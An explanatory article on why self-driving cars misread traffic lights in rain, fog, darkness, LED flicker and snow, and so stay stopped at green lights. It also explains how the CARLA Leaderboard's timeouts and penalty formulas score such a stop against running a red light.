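# Traffic light recognition failures in bad weather and self-driving cars that stay stopped at green lights

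## How a self-driving car reads a traffic light

Traffic light recognition software finds traffic signals in camera images, identifies the colour or arrow each one shows, and selects the signal that applies to the car's lane. The car's planning software uses the result to decide whether to stop or go. Rain, fog and darkness change the colours that a camera records, so a self-driving car may mistake a green light for a red one or fail to identify its colour. In both cases the car usually stops. Stopping is safe for a few seconds, but after that the car is holding at a green light and may have no way to detect that the light is green.

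Engineers call the self-driving car under discussion the ego vehicle, to tell it apart from the other traffic that it has to perceive.

### Why the colour has to come from a camera

Most self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensor. In the usual arrangement, described in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), cameras supply colour and texture, lidar supplies depth, and radar supplies speed and range even in bad weather. Lidar measures the distance and shape of objects by timing the return of laser pulses, while radar uses radio waves.

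A traffic light has the same shape, position and speed whether it shows red or green. Lidar and radar measure the echoes of their own pulses, not the light from the lamp, so they return much the same data in both cases. Fairfield and Urmson (2011) wrote in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, an early paper from Google, that the state of standard traffic lights "can only be perceived visually". A survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, still treats the camera as the dominant sensor for signals, with lidar and radar only assisting, because signals are small and their meaning depends on colour. Some signals also broadcast their state by radio, but such equipment is still sparse, according to Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, which describes a German research car.

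This means the car cannot check a light's colour against another sensor, as it can with objects. If a shadow looks like a pedestrian in a camera image, lidar can show that nothing is there. But no other sensor on an ordinary self-driving car can show that a light that looks red in the image is actually green.

### From image to decision

A neural network trained on labelled photographs first detects the traffic lights, drawing a box around each signal in the image and giving it a confidence score. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier systems and found that most developers retrain a general-purpose object detector, such as one of the YOLO family, on traffic lights. Some detectors locate and classify a signal in a single pass, while others locate it first and send the cropped image to a separate classifier.

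Much of the difficulty comes from how small distant signals appear in camera images. For the ATLAS dataset, Polley and colleagues labelled distant signals from the moment a person could recognise their state, usually when they were two to four pixels wide. This distance was about 50 metres for the car's wide-angle camera, 130 metres for the medium camera and 200 metres for the telephoto camera.

Classification comes next, or at the same time. The simplest classifiers distinguish only "stop" from "go". Many use red, yellow and green, and a smaller number also read arrows, which add many more classes. *TLD-READY* used 20 classes for the DriveU Traffic Light Dataset, a large German dataset, including "off" and the combined red and yellow that German signals show just before green. One of its detectors, YOLOv8x, had a mean average precision of 0.61 on that dataset over all 20 classes and 0.72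 on colour alone, which suggests that arrows are harder to recognise than colours. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a detector overlooks signals and when it reports them wrongly. Averaged over the classes, the same detector correctly reported only 54% of the signals in the test images, while 75% of its reports were right. The test images included small and sideways-facing signals that a driver could ignore, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a car at a stop line would go wrong. They suggest that a detector overlooks signals more often than it mislabels them.

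After identifying the colour of each signal, the software has to decide which one governs the car's own lane (the ego lane), a step researchers call relevance estimation. At a large junction the camera may see a red arrow for the left-turn lane, a green disc for the lanes going straight on, and further signals for the street beyond. One shortcut is to obey the largest and topmost signal in the picture. In the ATLAS team's own tests this failed in many cases, for instance when it selected an overhead signal instead of a nearer one that belonged to the lane. Polley and colleagues, in *TLD-READY*, used the arrows painted on the road instead and reached 96% accuracy on the DriveU images. The more established method is a map prior, a stored record of where the signals stand and which lanes they govern. Fairfield and Urmson mapped more than four thousand lights this way, so the car could use the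 map to find each light and match it to its lanes.

A camera delivers many images a second, and a detector will misread some of them. The software therefore smooths its readings over time, usually by accepting a change of state only after several recent images give the same reading. The ATLAS paper describes an earlier system, built by Possatti and colleagues, that acted on the most recent detection alone. Its predictions flickered, which gave the car rapidly changing instructions. Smoothing corrects errors that come and go, but not an error that repeats in every image.

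The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, receives only a single state, such as "red", for the relevant signal. It then places a stop at the line or lets the car through. It may not receive the pixels or the detector's uncertainty about them.

### Four errors and an unknown state

Failures anywhere in this chain reach the planner as one of four errors. A *false red* is a green light the car takes for red, and a *false green* is a red light it takes for green. A *missed light* is a signal the detector does not report, perhaps because a lorry hides it or it is too faint. The fourth error, *wrong light chosen*, occurs in relevance estimation, when the software obeys a signal meant for another lane, even though it may have read every colour in view correctly. A car going straight on that obeys the red arrow for left turns will behave exactly like a car with a false red,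 although its classifier made no mistake.

The recogniser can also output an *unknown state*, which is neither right nor wrong, when it finds no light or is not confident of any colour. Designers commonly set a confidence threshold, the probability that a reading must reach before the car acts on it, and readings below it become unknown. Zhao and colleagues list "off/unknown" as a single signal state, but the two need to be kept apart here because "off" means that the recogniser has found a signal with no lamps lit, while "unknown" means that it has not determined the signal's state.

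Designers must decide how the planner should treat a light whose state is "unknown". The ATLAS car treats it as red. Polley and colleagues report that Fairfield and Urmson's system assumed yellow wherever its classifier found nothing. Such caution makes sense because a false red delays the car, while a false green can send it into crossing traffic. Kapse refers to this danger when he uses a misclassified traffic light as his example of a small mistake that grows into a collision. But a cautious default also makes unnecessary stops more likely. If unknown counts as red, a missed light or an uncertain reading of a green light stops the car just as a false red does, and bad weather makes all three errors more likely.

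### Why the stop may have no end

A very simple model shows what is peculiar about this failure. Suppose that the car's behaviour at a signal has two states, "driving" and "stopped", and two rules for moving between them:

- From "driving" to "stopped": the governing signal reads anything other than green.
- From "stopped" to "driving": the governing signal reads green.

Real planners add a good deal to this rule, such as a calculation for yellow lights and a check for crossing traffic, but its core is realistic. Autoware's *Traffic Light*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source driving system, describes almost the same rule. Once the software has found a signal on its route, it sets a stop point for any colour other than green or the matching arrow. It also treats an out-of-date reading as an instruction to stop.

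If a self-driving car reads a green light as red, it stops. It starts moving again only when it reads the light as green, so it stays stopped for as long as the error lasts.

Most perception errors do not persist like this because the car keeps moving. A car that misjudges the distance to a parked van or brakes for a plastic bag still moves forward, if slowly, and usually gets a better view of the object. It can also correct a false red seen from 100 metres away, because the lamp appears larger in the image as the car approaches. Once the car stops at the line, it sees the same lamp from the same spot through the same rain, so each new image is nearly identical to the last.

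How long a car stays stopped at a green light depends less on its recogniser's average error rate than on how long the cause of the errors lasts. Suppose a recogniser misreads a green light in nine images out of ten, and the car takes 20 images a second and sets off at the first green reading. If the errors were independent of one another, the chance that the car would still be stopped after five seconds would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But a stationary camera's errors are not independent. If the glare or wet lens that spoiled the first image spoils all the others, the chance is close to 1 after five seconds and may be no lower after five minutes.

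Here, an *indefinite stop* means a halt at a signal that the car's decision rule will not end while the recognition error lasts. The stop need not be permanent, since the rain may ease or the sun may move. But waiting for another green phase does not help, because a car that misreads one will misread the next for the same reason.

A person can also override the rule and end the stop. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page in the Model Y owner's manual, describes a driver-assistance feature that slows the car for every signal it detects, even a green one, and stops unless the driver confirms that the car should continue. If the feature misreads a green light, the driver can keep the car moving by confirming. Autoware's *Traffic light design*, an older page, describes an interface that lets a remote operator overrule the stop-or-go decision, and lists failed detection as one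 reason to do so. A car with no driver and no remote operator has to rely on its two rules.

### Waits that look the same

From the pavement, or from the back seat, an indefinite stop looks like several ordinary events.

| Situation | What the signal shows | What the car reads | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite stop | Green | Red or unknown | A correct reading, or a person |
| Long red | Red | Red | The change to green |
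| Queue ahead | Green | Green | The vehicle in front moves off |
| Dark or broken signal | Nothing, or a stuck lamp | Off, unknown or red | A repair, or a separate rule for dead signals |

Distinguishing a car stopped indefinitely at a green light from one waiting at a long red requires records of both the signal's true colour and the colour the car reported. The car's readings alone are not enough, because they are "red" in both cases.

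A car may correctly recognize that a traffic light is dark and still not move, because it has no rule for what to do when no green is coming. Better recognition would not fix this. A dark signal is also not always broken. Polley and colleagues note that Germany has many on-demand signals that have two lamps, neither of them green, and stay off until something triggers them. A car that needs to see green before it moves would stay stopped at one of these signals even when it is off.

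### Modular systems, end-to-end agents and simulation

The chain described so far belongs to a *modular system*, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning and control. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this design's failures are fairly easy to interpret, but that information gets lost between one part and the next. Being able to interpret failures matters a great deal when a car stays stopped at a green light, because an engineer can look up the state that the planner received, see "red", and know which part to repair.

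An *end-to-end agent* is one trained network that turns sensor data into a path or into driving commands. Most such agents learn by imitating recorded drives. They may never produce a separate "red" that anyone can inspect, and they can stay stopped at a light for reasons unrelated to its colour. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker Qualcomm, describes a model that "stops well but cannot resume" because pulling away from rest is so rare in driving logs that the network barely learns it. The team trained an agent with extra weight on braking and pulling away, and added the task of naming the traffic light's state. The share of cases in which the agent overshot the stop line at red fell slightly, from 7.3% to 6.8%, but the share in which it wrongly stopped at green rose slightly, from 3.2% to 3.9%.

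Those percentages come from an open-loop test, in which the agent predicts the next five seconds of a recorded drive without steering the car. Such a test can count false stops but cannot show how long one would last, because the recorded car keeps driving whatever the agent predicts. Measuring that requires a closed-loop test, in which the agent's decisions control the car, usually in a simulator. The benchmarks most relevant here run on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator whose public ranking, the CARLA Leaderboard, penalises a car that does not move. A simulator also records the true colour of every signal at every moment. Researchers can compare that record with what the car perceived, or they can give the agent the true colour in place of its own perception, which is known as *privileged information*. If a car that was stuck at a green light drives off once it has the true colour,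 its recognition was at fault. If it stays stopped, the fault is in a later stage of the driving system.

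## What rain, fog and darkness do to a signal's recorded colour

A car stays stopped at a green light indefinitely only if the recognition error repeats in image after image. Bad weather can cause such an error by shifting the recorded colour of a green lamp towards red, which can produce a false red. It can also hide the lamp or weaken its recorded colour, so that the recogniser outputs an unknown state or misses the light. Some of these effects fade as the car approaches the stop line, while others last as long as the car stands there.

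| Cause | What happens to a green lamp in the image | Can green look red? | Does it last while the car stands still? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Turns pale and grey | Only if coloured light tints the fog | Usually eases on the approach |
| Drops on the lens or windscreen | Blurs into neighbouring lights | Yes, if a red light is close by | Yes, until something clears the drop |
| Wet road | Stays the same, but extra lights appear below it | Indirectly, if the car reads a red reflection instead | Yes, as long as the reflected light stays |
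| Overexposure at night | Turns white, with a coloured halo | Only if a red halo overlaps it | Yes, until the exposure changes |
| Low sun | Looks faint, while unlit lamps may glow | Yes | For minutes |
| LED flicker | Looks dark in some images | No | Sometimes, for many seconds |
| Snow on the lamp | Looks dim or disappears | No | Yes, until the snow melts or falls off |

### How a camera records green and red

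An ordinary colour camera stores each pixel as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. On a scale from 0 to 1, a green signal lamp might give (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The blue value is fairly high because signal green is slightly bluish.

Software often converts these numbers into hue and saturation. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation measures how far a colour is from grey, and is calculated by dividing the difference between the largest and smallest of the three numbers by the largest. For this lamp it is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.89. A grey or white pixel has a saturation of 0 and no hue.

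*AnchorReasoning* (2026), a set of annotated road scenes built on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses a colour rule to label traffic lights. On a hue scale from 0 to 180, the rule counts 0 to 25 and 160 to 180 as red, 20 to 50 as yellow, and 50 to 95 as green. A pixel must also reach a minimum saturation, 40 out of 255 for green and 50 for red.

Red and yellow overlap in this scheme, but green and red are far apart. A green lamp that loses saturation therefore appears colourless rather than the wrong colour. It would look red only if its hue changed greatly, which usually takes red or orange light from another source. Neural networks do not apply these fixed ranges, but they learn from the same pixel values.

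Some cars have cameras that record less colour. In *Weather and Light Level Classification for Autonomous Driving*, Dhananjaya, Kumar and Yogamani (2021) used an industrial front camera whose pixels measure either red light alone or all light together. Such a camera cannot distinguish green from blue, and it registers a green lamp only as light with little red in it. White light from fog or glare contains red, so it shifts the camera's reading of a green lamp towards red even when there is no red lamp in the scene.

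### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the lamp's light out of its path to the camera. They also scatter daylight or street lighting into the camera, which adds a grey veil. A common model treats each recorded value as a mixture of the two:

recorded = t × lamp + (1 − t) × fog, with t = exp(−3d/V)

Here t is the share of the lamp's own colour that survives, d is the distance to the lamp, and V is the visibility. When d equals V, t is about 0.05.

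Take a visibility of 100 metres, the green lamp above, and fog with a grey value of 0.6 in all three channels.

| Distance to the lamp | t | Recorded red, green, blue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.58, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 60 m | 0.17 | 0.52, 0.65, 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 20 m | 0.55 | 0.33, 0.76, 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.23, 0.82, 0.53 | 0.72 |

At 60 metres the lamp is a grey patch with a faint green tint, but its hue has not changed, because neutral grey adds equally to all three channels. Under the *AnchorReasoning* thresholds, this lamp would count as green up to about 70 metres away and as no colour beyond that, but never as red.

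The result changes if the fog is coloured. Suppose orange street lamps light the fog, giving it the values (0.8, 0.45, 0.2). At 60 metres the same green lamp gives (0.68, 0.52, 0.25), an orange that falls within the rule's range for red. At 20 metres it gives (0.42, 0.70, 0.36), which is green.

Fog alone is therefore unlikely to keep a car stopped indefinitely. It may make the car brake early, but the lamp's recorded colour recovers as the car approaches the stop line. If the car still misreads the light there, the cause is probably something else.

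An exception is fog so thick that visibility is only 30 metres, where the saturation at 20 metres is about 0.17, barely above the rule's threshold. Polley and colleagues note that signals in European cities stand close to the stop line, whereas many American signals hang on the far side of the junction, with more fog between them and a waiting car. The model leaves out the lamp's brightness. At night a lamp can be much brighter than the fog around it, so its colour may remain visible at greater distances than these figures suggest.

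### Water on the camera and on the road

A drop of water on the lens or windscreen bends light from one part of the scene onto pixels that should record another. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of car sensors, lists blur and spurious reflections as the main effects of large drops. If a drop covers the image of a green lamp near a red turn arrow or brake light, the red light can mix with the green.

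A drop can do this for as long as it stays in place. Airflow shifts the drops on a moving car and the view behind them keeps changing, but when the car is stationary, the same drop can cover the same lamp until a wiper, a cleaning jet or gravity removes it. Drops on two lenses rarely cover the same lamp at once, which is one reason to fit several cameras.

Wet roads cause a different error by reflecting signals, brake lights and shop signs, which adds a second set of lights below the lamp without changing the lamp's own pixels. Recognisers already confuse such lights with signals on dry roads. *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025) found that models which answer questions about images sometimes mistook red rear lights and illuminated signs for traffic lights. A car waiting behind a braking vehicle on a wet road has several such red lights in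 view until that vehicle moves.

### Exposure and halos at night

At night, headlamps, street lamps and traffic lights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them, according to *ISETHDR* (2024), a set of simulated driving scenes. Most image sensors cannot capture that range in a single shot, and an exposure long enough to show the road often badly overexposes the lights.

Each channel of a pixel has a maximum value, here 1, and the camera can't record light beyond it. If the exposure is four times too long, a green lamp of (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) is recorded as (0.4, 1, 1), a pale blue-green. At ten times, it is recorded as (1, 1, 1), or white. A red lamp of (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) becomes pale yellow at five times and white at ten, so with enough overexposure the two lamps can't be told apart by colour.

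The halo around the lamp usually keeps some colour. *Citizen Science to Assess Light Pollution with Mobile Phones* (2022) describes a project in which volunteers photographed street lamps. The project's software discarded every pixel with a channel at its maximum and took the lamp's colour from the halo. The same method could work for a traffic light that hangs alone, but it is less reliable where a green disc hangs beside a red arrow, because their halos can overlap.

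Darkness can also hide a second clue, the lit lamp's position in the housing. In daylight this helps to identify the lamp, since red is normally at the top and green at the bottom. According to *ISETHDR*, a small pixel may capture only a few dozen photons from a dark area during a 16-millisecond exposure. With 36 photons, random variation alone is about 6 photons, or 17%. A black housing against a dark sky can be lost in that noise, so the image shows the lit lamp but not its position in the housing.

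None of this improves while the car waits, because the lamp, the camera and the darkness stay the same.

### LED flicker

Shorter exposures preserve the lamp's colour, but they can miss the light from some LED signals. These signals switch on and off many times a second, too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a very short exposure may take its picture while the lamp is off.

If a lamp pulses 100 times a second and is dark for half of each 10-millisecond cycle, a one-millisecond exposure falls entirely within the dark half 40% of the time. An exposure of ten milliseconds or more always records some light, so flicker is mainly a problem in daytime, when exposures are short.

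The next image corrects the error only if it catches the lamp at a different point in its cycle. The cameras on Polley and colleagues' research car take an image every 50 milliseconds. A lamp that pulses 100 times a second completes exactly five cycles in that time, so every image catches it at the same point. If the lamp runs slightly fast, at 100.02 pulses a second, that point shifts by only 2% of a cycle each second, and the lamp could look dark in every image for 20 seconds.

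Flicker can make a green signal look unlit, but it cannot add red light. The recognition system then misses the light or classifies its state as unknown, and a car that treats unknown as red will still stop.

### Low sun and snow

When the sun is low and behind the car, it shines straight into the signal. Older signals have coloured lenses with reflectors behind them, and sunlight bouncing off a reflector can make an unlit lamp appear lit. Traffic engineers call this a sun phantom. If the red lamp appears lit while sunlight washes out the green one, the camera records a green signal as red.

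When the sun is low in front of the car, its light scatters inside the camera and on any dirt or water on the glass, and the signal fades into the glare.

The sun moves by its own width in about two minutes, so an effect that needs the sun in exact alignment can pass during a long wait. General glare lasts much longer, often through many signal changes.

LED signal lamps give off less heat at the front than the bulbs they replaced, so snow that the wind packs against them may not melt. If snow covers only the green lamp, the camera still records a clear red but records no colour when the signal turns green. The car cannot detect a green light until a person or a change in the weather clears the lamp.

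### How often recognisers confuse red and green

*AnchorReasoning* reports how often systems mistake red for green or green for red, which is more useful here than the overall detection performance most researchers report. People labelled 11,318 lamps by hand to check the colour rule described above, and the rule matched their labels on 97.8% of them. The rule confused red and green in 0.40% to 1.34% of cases, depending on the batch of images.

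Yellow was much harder to identify, as the overlapping hue ranges would suggest. The rule found only 42% of the yellow lamps in one batch. Looser limits raised this to 87%, but then only 6% of the lamps classified as yellow were actually yellow, because the rule also began classifying red lamps as yellow.

*AnchorReasoning* also covers eight vision-language models, networks that take in images and produce text. After training on the dataset, they confused red and green in 1.3% to 4.4% of cases. They were much larger than the colour rule but had a harder task, because they also had to find the relevant lights and describe the whole scene.

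The figures combine red lights mistaken for green with green lights mistaken for red, but only the second error leaves a car waiting at a green light. The Kyber-E2E driving agent made that error in simulation. The figures also do not separate good weather from bad. The model test used about one image per recording, so it cannot show whether a model that confused the colours in one image would have kept doing so.

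### Recognition scores in bad weather

Detectors do poorly in rain partly because their training data contains few images of it. Polley and colleagues found no rain images in the public DriveU and LISA datasets and only a few, with very light rain, in Bosch's. Their own models performed much worse in rain, so they added 2,776 images of medium to heavy rain to the ATLAS dataset, about 8% of its total. Adding ATLAS to the training data raised one detector's score on the ATLAS test images from 0.53 to 0.72. But ATLAS also adds new camera angles and arrow types, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rain images.

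Three other experiments compared scores by weather:

- da Silva and Camargo Junior, in *Assessing the Impact of Fog on Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, trained a YOLOv8 detector on 7,892 street images and tested it on 2,008 more. The fog was synthetic: a neural network had added it to clear images.
- Kwan (2025), in *Blind Spots in Autonomous Vision*, a student project, trained the same type of detector on 900 images taken in good conditions. The test set had 99 photographs each of rain, snow and fog.
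- *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) compared a detector with basic training against one whose training included extra images. The table gives the results for basic training.

| Study | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva and Camargo Junior | 0.622 | 0.005 | – | – | – |
| Kwan | 0.599 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.217 | – |
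| *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* | 0.227 | 0.095 | 0.048 | – | 0.015 |

The scores are for traffic lights. They cannot be compared across rows because the images and tasks differ, but the drops within each row are large.

Fog and darkness also lower detection scores more for traffic lights than for bigger objects, since a lamp a few pixels wide has little detail to lose. In da Silva and Camargo Junior's fog test, the score for cars fell from 0.81 to 0.25, about a third of its original value, while the score for traffic lights fell to less than a hundredth. At night, the Instruct Pix2Pix study's score for vehicles fell by a third, and its score for traffic lights fell by more than nine tenths.

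Much of the drop in the detector's score in synthetic fog occurs because it was not trained on foggy images. When da Silva and Camargo Junior trained it on a mixture of clear and foggy images, its score for traffic lights in fog rose from 0.005 to 0.429, while its score in clear weather fell only slightly, to 0.601. A detector they trained only on foggy images scored just 0.016 on clear ones. Poor visibility cannot explain that failure, because clear images are easier to see. The detector had probably learned the look of the artificial fog, so the near-zero score in the table may reflect the fog generator as much as real fog.

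Kwan avoided that problem by using real photographs, but the clear-weather score seems to come from the same collection as the training images, while the bad-weather photographs came from elsewhere. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the change of source. Recall was lowest in fog, where the detector found only 18% of the lights. The overall score was lower in rain than in fog, which Kwan attributed to reflections and water drops on the lens. That explanation fits the optics, but the project did not test it separately.

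Gakhar, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *TLDR*, tried to adapt detectors to bad weather without labelling new images. They added artificial rain and fog to two public datasets. They then used a Fourier transform, which separates an image's broad patterns of brightness from its fine detail, to replace the broad patterns in clear images with those from rainy or foggy ones. The lamps stayed in the same places, so the old labels still applied. Averaged over several detectors, recall in the artificial weather rose by 19.9% in relative terms and precision by 7.7%. The larger gain in recall suggests that this kind of weather makes detectors miss lights more often than it makes them report lights wrongly.

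Detectors often do better on green than on red. Kwan's detector scored 0.389 for green and 0.320 for red in snow, and *VATLD* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting traffic light detectors, describes one that did better on green lamps and worst on dark, ambiguous ones. These results don't show that false reds are unlikely, because each green lamp that a detector calls red also lowers its score for red, as a wrong report of that colour. Measuring how often a detector reports green as red requires a table of which colours it mistook for which.

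Recognisers may also perform worse while driving than their scores on separate images suggest. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested three traffic sign recognisers and found that accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on continuous video. Combining readings over time raised accuracy by about 11 points.

### A detector that discards the images it cannot clean

One traffic light recogniser, which runs on a small in-car computer, appears to work almost as well in bad conditions as in good ones. *Closing the Loop in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis (Forneris, 2026), reports that it scored 84.6% on clean images and between 84.4% and 84.8% on images with simulated rain or blur.

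Those figures describe a system in which a classifier first checks whether each image is clean, rainy or blurred. If the image is degraded, another program tries to remove the rain or blur, and the classifier checks it again. Only images that pass reach the detector, and the system discards the rest.

The detector was less robust by itself. Its score fell from 84.6% to 79.0% in simulated rain and to 49.4% in the strongest blur. Training it on degraded images raised its score in rain only slightly, to 80.8%, and lowered its score on clean images to 80.5%.

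After cleaning, about 91% of the images flagged as rainy passed the second check, compared with 30% of those with strong blur. The score of 84.8% for strong blur therefore covers less than a third of the strongly blurred images. Discarding the rest is reasonable in a car with a driver, because the system prompts the driver to take over when it discards two out of five images. It returns control to the car only after 25 seconds without a degraded image.

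If a wet lens spoils every image, a driverless car's system discards them all and has no reading of the green light. It then treats the signal's state as unknown instead of misreading it as red, but a cautious rule would keep the car stopped in either case.

The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. A neural network generated the rain at a single intensity, and the blur imitated an attack that uses sound to shake the camera's stabiliser. Forneris notes that the classifier would need retraining for fog, low light or lens flare.

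### Why traffic signs are a poor guide

In the largest set of results from real roads, however, a system missed a smaller share of traffic signs in rain than in clear weather, and a smaller share at night than by day. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, tested the system on 221,068 driving sequences from more than 60 countries. It missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.38% in light rain, 0.34% in moderate rain, 0.44% in heavy rain and 0.72% in fog. It missed 0.17% at night and 0.67% by day.

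Results for road signs do not show that rain and darkness are harmless to traffic light recognition. Lazar and colleagues think that drivers slow down in bad weather, which gives the system more images of each sign before the car passes it. They also point out that signs have reflective coatings that shine brightly in headlights, and that people checking the results at night may have missed distant signs.

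Traffic lights share few of these advantages. The system used lidar along with its camera, and a sign's reflective surface returns a strong lidar signal, but lidar cannot detect which lamp of a traffic light is lit. A car can store one good image of a sign on the approach and rely on it because the sign's meaning stays the same, but a traffic light may have changed since the last good image, so the car needs a new one before it can go. Driving slowly helps with signs because the car takes each image from a slightly different place, but a car stopped at the line takes every image from the same place.

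## How the CARLA Leaderboard scores a car that does not move

If a car on the CARLA Leaderboard reads a green light as red and stands still for too long, the organisers end its route early. How much this lowers the car's score depends on which time limit it reaches first and on how the scoring formula weighs a stop against running a red light.

### Routes, scenarios and weather

A Leaderboard test sends the car along fixed routes through simulated towns. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe 90 training routes in one town, averaging 8.67 kilometres, and 20 validation routes in another, averaging 12.39 kilometres. The routes that decide the ranking are secret and lie in a third town. The car receives a list of points to pass, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, and a command for each, such as turning left at the junction. It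 has to read the signals itself. Under the current rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the organisers ban teams that use privileged information.

Each route contains about 100 scenarios, roughly one every hundred metres. A scenario is a traffic situation that the simulator sets up for the car being tested. In a simple one from CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*, a car ahead slows down and stops, and the scenario ends when the tested car has stopped close behind it or time runs out.

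The release notes for CARLA's scenario software describe scenarios at junctions with traffic lights, including a left turn across oncoming traffic and a right turn into a stream of traffic. Another scenario turns the next light green for the ego vehicle, but this does not help a car that mistakes green for red.

The routes include rain, fog, sunset and night. When a route has several kinds of weather, the simulator changes from one to the next based on how much of the route the car has completed. The rain or fog around a stopped car therefore does not ease as it might on a real road.

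### Four limits on a slow or stationary car

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario timeout | The car fails to get through a staged scenario within four minutes | A penalty, after which the simulator releases the car to continue |
| Agent blocked | The car does nothing for 180 simulated seconds | The route ends |
| Route timeout | The whole route takes too long | The route ends |
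| Minimum speed | The car drives more slowly than nearby traffic | A penalty each time the car completes a quarter of the route |

Simulated seconds measure time inside the simulation, which can run faster or slower than real time. In a sample result that CARLA publishes, 85.6 simulated seconds took 21 seconds of real time.

The scenario timeout exists because some scenarios could otherwise hold the car forever. At four minutes, it is longer than the 180-second blocking limit, so a car that stands still ought to reach the blocking limit first. CARLA's documentation does not explain how the two limits interact, but they most likely measure different things. The four minutes probably run from the start of the scenario, while the car is still approaching, and continue whether or not it moves. The 180 seconds cover unbroken inactivity, so the count should restart whenever the car moves.

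If that is right, two cars with the same recognition error can end up with different penalties:

- The first car reaches the stop line 20 seconds after the scenario starts and never moves again. The blocking rule ends its route at 200 seconds, 40 seconds before the scenario would have timed out. The car receives no timeout penalty.
- The second car also reaches the line after 20 seconds, but at 120 seconds a single correct reading lets it creep forward before it stops again. The inactivity count restarts, so the scenario times out at 240 seconds and the car receives the penalty. The blocking rule ends its route at 300 seconds.

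Between 240 and 300 seconds, the second car is free to go but stays stopped. The release is meant for a car blocked by other traffic or an obstacle, and it does not correct a false red.

A car that never moves after stopping will therefore reach the scenario timeout only if it stopped more than a minute into the scenario. Time spent at a light that is actually red also counts as inactivity, so a car that waits through a minute of red has two minutes left to recognise the green.

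When a car stops at a signal with no staged scenario, only the blocking rule and the route timeout can end the wait, so a count of scenario timeouts misses some indefinite stops. The count also includes delays with other causes. For example, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that collisions often lead to scenario timeouts and blocked routes.

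The other two rules matter less at a single light. The route timeout depends partly on the distance driven, so a stationary car probably gains no extra time, but 180 seconds of inactivity will usually end the route first. The minimum-speed rule applies only when the car completes a quarter of the route. A car whose route ends at 40% never completes the quarter in which it stopped, so the rule does not penalise that stop. But a car that waits two minutes at a green light and then drives on may well receive the penalty.

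The results file lists scenario timeouts, blocked cars and red-light violations under separate headings, but has none for stopping at a green light. Researchers have to find such stops from the simulator's record of the signals.

### The price of a stop and the price of a red light

The driving score for a route is R × P. R is the percentage of the route that the car completed, and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes.

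CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines P as a product:

P = p₁ⁿ¹ × p₂ⁿ² × …

Each kind of infraction has its own factor p, and n is the number of times it happened. Two scenario timeouts, for example, give 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Version 2.1, which replaced it in March 2025, adds the infractions up instead:

P = 1/(1 + Σ c·n)

Here c is the coefficient for each kind of infraction.

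| Infraction | Factor p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The first infraction reduces P by almost the same amount in both versions, but the difference grows as infractions repeat. Five scenario timeouts reduce P to 0.17 in version 2.0 and to 0.33 in version 2.1.

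A false green can make a car run a red light, and a false red can make it time out in a scenario. Both infractions carry the same penalty in each version, but a false red lowers the score more if the car never moves again, because the car also loses credit for the rest of its route.

Take a car that meets a signal after 40% of its route, with no earlier infractions:

| What the car does | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
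|---|---|---|
| Reads the light correctly and finishes | 100 | 100 |
| Runs a red light and finishes | 70 | 71.4 |
| Runs a red light, hits a vehicle and finishes | 42 | 47.6 |
| Stands still until the route ends, with no timeout | 40 | 40 |
| Runs a red light, hits a vehicle and a pedestrian, and finishes | 21 | 32.3 |
| Stays stopped, with one scenario timeout | 28 | 28.6 |

Under version 2.1, the car that stays at a green light and times out scores 40/1.4, or 28.6, while the car that runs a red light and finishes scores 100/1.4, or 71.4. If the second car also hit a vehicle and a pedestrian but still finished, it would score higher than the car that timed out. Under version 2.0, those collisions would have brought its score below that of the stopped car.

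A collision can leave a car blocked, but some cars still finish their routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a turn in which their agent hit an oncoming vehicle, returned to its lane and completed the route.

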